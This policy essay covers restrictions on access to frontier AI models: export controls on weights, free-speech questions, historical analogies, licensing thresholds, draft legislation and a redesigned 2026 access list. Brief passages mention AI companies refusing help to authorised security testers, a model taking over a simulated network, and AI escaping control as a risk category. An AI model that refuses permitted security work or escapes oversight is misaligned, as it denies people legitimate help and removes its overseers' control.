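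Publishing a model's weights removes the ability to cut off access to it. Gomes notes that adapting a published model can cost as little as $200, and that the American control on weights announced in January 2025, which the Trump administration later rescinded, exempted weights that were already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. One is the moment before an American developer publishes its weights. American officials cannot control whether a Chinese developer publishes, but they could still put pressure on American companies that host its models.

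### Who pays for the work

The 2014 pause worked because the laboratories depended on federal grants, whereas frontier developers do not. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion in 2026. If the government stopped funding risky AI research, universities would have to stop while companies carried on, which would concentrate the work further.

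Officials can still threaten to stop buying from a company. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Daniel Bernstein in his encryption lawsuit, estimates that the Defense Department's supply-chain label would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic has other customers, while a virology laboratory may have no funder besides the government.

Frontier AI does share one difficulty with the research pause, whose rules had to apply before scientists knew what an experiment would produce. A developer also has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone knows everything the model can do. A broad rule will restrict harmless models, but a narrow one may miss a dangerous model until its weights are public and can't be recalled.

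### Do the encryption controls foretell failure?

*The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, says "We already ran this experiment." The comparison with encryption controls predates the June order. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, reported in 2024 that the Center for Data Innovation was citing those controls as a warning against restricting open-source AI.

Whether the encryption controls failed depends on their aim. The National Research Council reported that they slowed the spread of encryption, as officials intended, but never stopped determined people from getting it. Anyone who predicts the same failure for AI should say whether they mean that controls can't stop the technology or can't delay it.

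Controls on AI might cause a shorter delay than the controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Few foreign customers went looking for encryption then, so most kept the weak version that came with American software. Businesses do look for good AI models, and some can switch by changing a line of code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the closed frontier is about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and the gap has stayed about the same for several years.

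Graylin and Rosenwasser believe that denying access drives customers to foreign suppliers. After the June order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", much as an Estonian firm once advertised encryption with no export restrictions. They also argue that American chip controls pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026.

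This evidence is suggestive, but low prices could explain much of the rise, and nobody knows how strong Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. When the US allowed some exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its own developers from buying it. The earlier controls may have led China to avoid depending on American suppliers, or China may have wanted its own chip industry anyway.

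Schiffer (2026) says in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Even if he is right, a control might still serve a different aim by giving defenders a few useful months.

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Muffett prefers a comparison with Unix, an operating system that AT&T let universities study under strict legal terms. Programmers largely ignored the terms and passed the code around privately, and those who had it gained influence over those who didn't. Linux, a free alternative, eventually made the secret worthless, but by his own account that took about 20 years. His example also combines two ways of losing control, copying and independent development. Better security can prevent the theft of a company's weights, but it can't stop a competitor from building an equally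 good model.

EFF objects partly on technical grounds, arguing that Mythos may be only a modest improvement and that others are closing the gap. The claim about the gap has held up well, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within months. The claim that the improvement is modest is doubtful, because Mythos Preview took over a simulated network that every earlier model had failed to take over. EFF also warns that officials can easily abuse export controls. That warning has better support from the 1990s, when companies kept quiet for fear of losing licences.

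*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science, and calls for governments to approve powerful models before release. The nuclear comparison suits the making of a frontier model, which takes scarce equipment, but encryption is the better comparison for a published model, because anyone can copy it once a single copy is online.

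### Would free speech protect weights?

In 1999 and 2000, the appeals courts that heard Daniel Bernstein's and Peter Junger's encryption cases treated source code as speech, but neither case settled whether the export rules were constitutional. If publishing model weights is also speech, the First Amendment could block a rule against it.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks the earlier cases that treated source code as speech don't extend to model weights. Programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas. Weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't understand by reading, and their main use is to tell a computer what to do. People could learn something from weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this isn't enough to make them speech. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the law professor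 Orin Kerr, who observed that handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain it but doesn't make the padlock speech.

He considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data, which may be protected even though few people can read it. He answers that people mostly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world. He allows exceptions, such as someone publishing weights to protest regulation, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

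Another of Rozenshtein's exceptions, that people may have a right to use AI models, matters more after June 2026. A government can't ban a video game just because the program that runs it isn't speech, and the same may be true of an AI model. In 2024 he thought this right would rarely protect weights, because most people used hosted models and didn't need a copy. That reasoning is weaker if officials can also switch off the hosted model. An order that ends all use of a model may therefore be harder to defend against a free-speech challenge than a ban on publishing its weights.

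A ruling in February 2026 supports Rozenshtein's general approach. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, had challenged a New Jersey law against giving unlicensed people files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous appeals court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Judges must consider five things:

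- what kind of code it is
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

The court never decided whether the gun files were speech, because the company included too little about them in its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) therefore suggests that technology companies could still claim speech protection if they can show that their code is expressive.

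Most published weights would probably do badly on this test, since their main purpose is to run on a computer. A research group that released a small model so others could study its internal workings would have a better case.

In August, Defense Distributed's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to resolve a conflict between the New Jersey ruling and the one in Junger's case (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The court in Junger's case treated source code as speech first and considered its function only when asking whether the government could justify its rule. Under the New Jersey ruling, the publisher must first prove that the code expresses something. Until the Supreme Court resolves the conflict, the outcome could depend on where a publisher sues.

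Even if courts treated model weights as speech, they might still uphold restrictions on them. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs could be speech between programmers, but upheld the ban on it because the law targeted what the code did.

Research papers and training code have much stronger First Amendment protection than weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the algorithms that train a model as speech because people write, read and discuss them. If so, the government might be able to stop a developer from publishing weights but not from explaining how it made them, and a well-funded competitor could learn from the explanation. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear but even so recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

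### Two restrictions that lasted longer

The government abandoned the encryption controls and replaced the research pause. Those two cases are too few to conclude that restrictions on technology never last, and the Cold War trade embargo and nuclear secrecy have better reputations.

For 45 years from 1949, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to coordinate limits on exports of strategic technology, especially computers, to the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry judge in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (ChinaTalk) that CoCom worked, despite export lists that at first included typewriters and despite constant smuggling. In the early 1980s, for example, Japan's Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state company supplied machine tools that helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines.

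CoCom's embargo strengthened America's early lead in computing. Soviet computers rarely sold even in other Eastern Bloc countries. But the Soviet Union was partly to blame for its own lag. Its ministries and spy agencies bid against each other for the same smuggled machines. A truck factory, a military plant and the state tourism company might all be after one IBM computer. Some of the lag would presumably have existed without the embargo.

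The embargo also gave American officials power over companies in allied countries. The US punished the Norwegian supplier and banned imports of Toshiba products. Galeev and Sastry think the response was harsh partly because Americans feared losing to Japan's technology industry, so the embargo against the Soviet Union may also have helped the US compete commercially with an ally.

CoCom is a reasonable guide to controls on AI chips, which are physical goods from few suppliers, but a poor one to controls on model weights. Even for chips the comparison is imperfect, because China is a stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was. It sells technology worldwide, recruits foreign experts and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals.

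Nuclear secrecy began with physicists. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, chose heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Keeping the result secret may have slowed a dangerous rival, although the Germans' own mistake caused much of the delay.

After the Second World War, Congress made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside the government. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group having one.

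Secrecy only partly explains that. Mark and Scher point out that the basic science was public before the war and that building weapons took enormous infrastructure. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also helped. By contrast, someone with stolen model weights needs only computers, which are easier to obtain. Classifying AI research would also be legally difficult, because courts presume that the government may not block publication in advance unless it shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

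Nuclear controls are the clearest case of a restriction preserving a concentration of power. A few states kept a means of coercion that nearly all others agreed not to acquire. Many people accept that inequality because they consider the spread of nuclear weapons worse. So evidence that a restriction concentrates power doesn't by itself show that the restriction is a mistake.

### Which lessons carry over?

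The lesson that applies best to frontier AI is that discretion gives officials opportunities to misuse their power. Encryption companies were afraid to criticise the officials who licensed them, the agency funding a virus experiment could decide whether to exempt it, and the Toshiba sanctions may have had a commercial motive. These cases involved different technologies and kinds of restriction. Officials who can switch off a hosted model have at least as much opportunity to misuse their power.

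The lesson about foreign supply also applies, perhaps more strongly than before. CoCom depended on cooperation among the leading producers of technology. Today, Chinese companies are the closest behind American AI developers, and American rules can't stop them from publishing their models' weights. A restriction that only American companies obey can delay access to the newest abilities, but it gives customers a reason to try a Chinese model.

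The past cases only weakly support three predictions about frontier AI. The spread of PGP doesn't prove that nobody can control a hosted model. The benefits of encryption don't prove that publishing a model capable of attacks would make people safer. Nuclear secrecy gives little reason to expect restrictions on weights to last for decades, because copying weights, unlike building a nuclear weapon, takes no rare material.

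The cases give mixed evidence on whether restrictions protect the companies already ahead. The encryption controls favoured large American firms over American specialists but helped some foreign newcomers. The embargo and nuclear secrecy lasted much longer and protected the leading countries more clearly. This suggests only weakly that duration matters, because there are so few cases and so many other causes.

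If it does, a single AI restriction of a few months should have little lasting effect on the market. But developers release new frontier models several times a year. If officials or companies restrict each one and approve the same customers every time, those customers will always get the newest model first. A hospital that is never approved would stay months behind, even if each restriction lasted only a few months.

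## Can access be limited without handing power to those who control it?

In June 2026, a hospital that wanted to use Mythos 5 could not find out how to get onto the government's list of approved organisations. Officials could have told it how to apply, and given reasons if they refused, without opening the model to everyone. Researchers, lawyers, legislators and AI companies have proposed rules of this kind. Most of these rules would slow officials down or let more people use a dangerous model.

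### Published criteria, reasons and appeals

Toh and Jain want an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to sort AI systems into three tiers and publish the criteria. Anyone could use the weakest systems, users of stronger ones might have to register, and only vetted organisations could use frontier models. The body would judge each system on its capability, autonomy, potential harm in its field, purpose and safety record. The strictest result would decide the tier, so a moderately capable model that works unsupervised for long periods could be placed in the top tier.

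Published criteria make it harder for officials to favour companies they already know, because a rejected applicant can check whether it qualified. But criteria can be vague. Toh and Jain would grant frontier access partly according to "legitimate need", and an official could interpret that phrase to include or exclude almost anyone. Applicants therefore also need written reasons for a rejection and a way to appeal to someone who did not make the decision.

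Licensing frontier AI takes staff and time. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear safety rules as tested examples for AI licensing to follow. But approving a new aircraft or drug usually takes years, and a frontier model may be out of date within months. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, and preferred standards enforced by a dedicated regulator. Under that approach, new developers could start without permission. But if a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator that acts only after release is too late to limit access.

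### Restrictions that expire

A head start with an end date won't continue just because nobody gets round to ending it. Encryption, for example, stayed on the American munitions list long after banks began to depend on it.

Legislators already use end dates in AI bills. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. That would be far too long for an access list, since open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in hacking this year. With a 90-day limit, officials would have to justify the list once or twice before open models caught up.

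Officials might renew every restriction automatically, so each renewal should require new evidence. A restriction could also lapse too early because an office missed a deadline. That mistake would be easy to correct for a hosted model but impossible once the weights were published.

### Testing open and closed models alike

If only open-weight models had to pass safety tests, closed developers would gain an advantage over some of their cheapest competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the same requirement for all sufficiently capable models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, outside experts would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the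 law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees with testing by capability and exempting smaller developers, but doesn't think AI companies should set the thresholds alone.

Tse and colleagues would set stricter limits for open-weight models because their developers can't add safeguards after release. This is reasonable, but a company could then sell access to a model while a competitor was not allowed to publish a similar one. Equal testing therefore reduces closed developers' advantage but doesn't remove it.

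Testing before release also misses models that a company keeps to itself. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view. Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Such evaluators could notice if a few executives were using an unreleased model without limits, which no rule about customers would reveal. The company would have to trust them with its secrets, and the public would depend on them to report what they saw.

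### Should the rules depend on a developer's size?

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

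In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. It has two revenue thresholds, $50 million and $5 billion, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Another tracker, BillTrack50, reports that the largest developers would need ongoing assessments by licensed outside verifiers.

In the earlier invented case, a rule costs every developer $20 million a year, and developers keep 10 percent of revenue as profit. The burden on a company that has just crossed a threshold depends on where the threshold is.

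| Revenue threshold | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 400% |
| $500 million | 4% | 40% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 4% |

A revenue threshold of $500 million exempts the companies that such a cost would ruin, but it also gives a growing company a reason to stay below it. A company with $500 million in revenue makes $50 million in profit. Once the rule applies, it needs $700 million in revenue to make the same profit. Some owners might prefer to sell to a larger rival. Phasing in the duties would reduce this problem.

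Revenue, however, is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models could be. A new company with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a frontier model and still fall below New York's threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, it defended exemptions for startups by arguing that they were less likely to develop powerful models. That is probably still true of most startups, but Z.ai says GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at hacking without a new base model, so developers may not need to train an expensive new one to reach dangerous abilities.

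Lawmakers could instead regulate models by the amount of computing used to train them. Quartz reported that Anthropic's June framework proposed mandatory tests above 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risk. This threshold catches the investor-funded company but can miss efficient developers. Moonshot AI used roughly an eleventh of the computing power to match an OpenAI model. A developer that efficient could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 9 × 10²⁴, and so fall below the threshold. Toh and Jain would therefore use computing only as a first indicator and rely mainly on tests of dangerous abilities.

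The state thresholds seem to spare new competitors but miss some dangerous models. A short test for every model near the frontier, with public money for small developers, would catch many of those models. Full audits and paperwork could then apply only to large companies and to developers whose models did badly on the test. This may be difficult to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

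### Room for small defenders and researchers

Toh and Jain would give auditors and security testers their own class of access to all but the weakest models. Mishcon de Reya, whose security work includes attacking systems with the owner's permission, also supports tiered access with real accountability. It says AI companies regularly refuse to help with such work, even when the tester has a contract and written authorisation.

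Access for more defenders weakens the advantage of large customers but gives attackers more accounts to steal. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one breach among *n* organisations is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 10 percent for 100 organisations and 63 percent for 1,000. If 20 equally careful security firms each served 50 hospitals, they could cover the same 1,000 organisations with a 2 percent chance of a breach. The firms would have some power over the hospitals, though much less than a single supplier would. The developer could also shut off a stolen account once it noticed the theft.

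### Public computing

Researchers who can't afford frontier models depend on the companies that make them. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, worries that a few companies now decide which research is permissible. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he proposes a "research commons" with its own computing power and access to the best models, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies.

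He estimates that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars. He accepts that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards methods those companies overlook. Their research could help outsiders check companies' safety claims and might reduce the leaders' technical advantage. It would not give businesses an alternative supplier unless someone turned it into a product.

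Public computing needs its own rules, because whoever allocates the machines decides which research goes ahead. It would also add another institution that has to protect valuable model weights from theft.

### Who should be able to block a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk reports civil penalties of up to $10 million for violating such an order. An emergency order takes effect quickly, possibly before a court can review it. The June controls, imposed under a different law, ended after 18 days, before any judge could rule on them, and officials can do a lot of damage to a company they dislike in that time.

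Making officials go to court before they restrict a model better protects a company from retaliation, but it also gives a dangerous model more time to do harm. For open weights, a delay of one day may be too long. A compromise would let an emergency order take effect at once but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge approved it. Officials would have to show the judge their classified evidence, and the company would need a lawyer with a security clearance who could respond to it. Two weeks offline would still be expensive for a company that had done nothing wrong.

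### Anthropic drafts its own rules

When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. In October, after Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, critics complained that the company's proposed rules were too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the bill with the FRONTIER Act.

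| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | need a licence and must follow conflict-of-interest rules | register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | the Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | a federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| Harm that justifies stopping it | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | the same, but only from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI escaping control |
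| State laws on frontier AI | mostly overridden | mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft bill would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but an evaluator chosen for its leniency might find fewer such risks.

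The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thinks the bill would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

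The instruction to consider the harm a block would cause could also favour incumbents. If two models are equally dangerous, blocking the one with a hundred million users does more harm to its developer and customers, so the larger company has a stronger argument in court. Otherwise the draft does little to burden Anthropic's rivals. Cheap audits would suit small developers too, and every company would gain protection from arbitrary orders. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company that officials had already targeted and that now wants to protect itself. This explanation fits the text better than the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to shut out competitors.

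The draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". Hashim does think, though, that the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthropic says the bill contains sensible policies it has promoted since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told lawmakers its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Anthropic told them this only after the bill leaked and drew criticism. Legislators have good reason to consult incumbents, who know a great deal about frontier models, but should publish companies' drafts early enough for others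 to object.

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and in November he added speed limits to his principles for legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow. A speed limit could preserve Anthropic's lead over the other companies it bound, but it could also help competitors outside its reach catch up.

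### Stronger defences instead of tighter access

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that governments should put resilience first, spending more on fixing software and upgrading critical systems and putting less effort into keeping strong models scarce. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), warning that limiting AI to a few providers concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

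This strategy has a large advantage over any access list because nobody has to decide whom to trust. A repaired hospital network is safer from human hackers and from both American and Chinese models. But repairs are slow and expensive. The Stimson essay says new software flaws are already appearing faster than many organisations can fix them, and the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

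The essay argues that restrictions divert money and attention from defence, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to repairs. Glasswing partners used restricted access to Mythos to find flaws in their own software, so restriction and defence can support each other. The essay also acknowledges that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Biology is harder, because a vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software fix. If an open-weight model could help someone make a new virus six months after the first closed model could, and a vaccine took a year or more to develop and distribute, the defence would arrive too late. Amodei made a similar argument about open weights in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also wants to slow the improvement of models so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up.

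Some defences don't require knowing which virus will be used. Suppliers can screen DNA orders, cities can test wastewater for new diseases, and governments can stockpile masks. These measures could reduce the harm from an attack, but there is little evidence about how much they would help against a deliberately designed pathogen. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking, provided tests show that a model gives dangerous help. The laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 did not show such help.

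Tse and colleagues include society's resilience among the factors that determine how much risk a release may carry. A government could build on this by announcing which defences must be in place before a restriction ends. Companies and officials would then find it harder to keep extending the restriction.

### Rewriting the June list

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the shutdown, the Commerce Department let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Under the designs above, the process could have gone as follows.

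1. Commerce names the ability it fears and explains how it tested for it, but keeps details that would help attackers secret. Fable 5 stays available unless officials can show that it adds danger beyond other models on sale.
2. Organisations that already have Mythos 5 keep it while officials check them. If one partner worries officials, they suspend that partner and tell it why.
3. Commerce publishes the entry conditions. An applicant must run, maintain or defend systems that other people depend on, secure its accounts, and let Anthropic keep records of its use. Foreign organisations may apply but face an extra check on who controls them.
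4. Commerce reserves a third of new places for small defenders and outside researchers. Small hospitals can get help through shared security firms.
5. Officials answer each application within two weeks and give written reasons for a refusal. If they miss the deadline, the applicant gets limited provisional access. A panel independent of Commerce hears appeals.
6. A judge reviews the order within 14 days. It ends after 90 days unless Commerce presents new evidence.
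7. Commerce regularly publishes the numbers of applications and approvals and the waiting times, by size of organisation and by country.

South Korean and European partners could have kept working in June, and a small security firm would have known how to apply. The published figures would also have let outsiders check whether large companies got access faster than equally qualified small ones.

The second step carries the greatest risk. If foreign intelligence officers were using a partner's account, they would keep their access until officials identified that partner. Commerce avoided this danger by cutting off every foreign user, but that also took the model from defenders who had done nothing wrong. Provisional access could also let in a well-disguised attacker, so those accounts would need tight limits on what they could do.

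The 90 days would have ended on 10 September. By then Commerce would have had to consider GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had planned to publish at the end of August. If tests showed that attackers could get most of what they wanted from GLM-5.3, the restriction would have become hard to justify. If Mythos 5 was still much more dangerous, Commerce could have asked for another 90 days.

These rules would bind only the government. When Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners in April, it did not have to give rejected organisations reasons or a chance to appeal. Congress could extend the same duties to any developer that sells a model to some customers and withholds it from others on safety grounds. A developer that found the duties too burdensome could keep the model for its own staff, and outsiders could then learn how it was using the model only through embedded evaluators or similar inspections.
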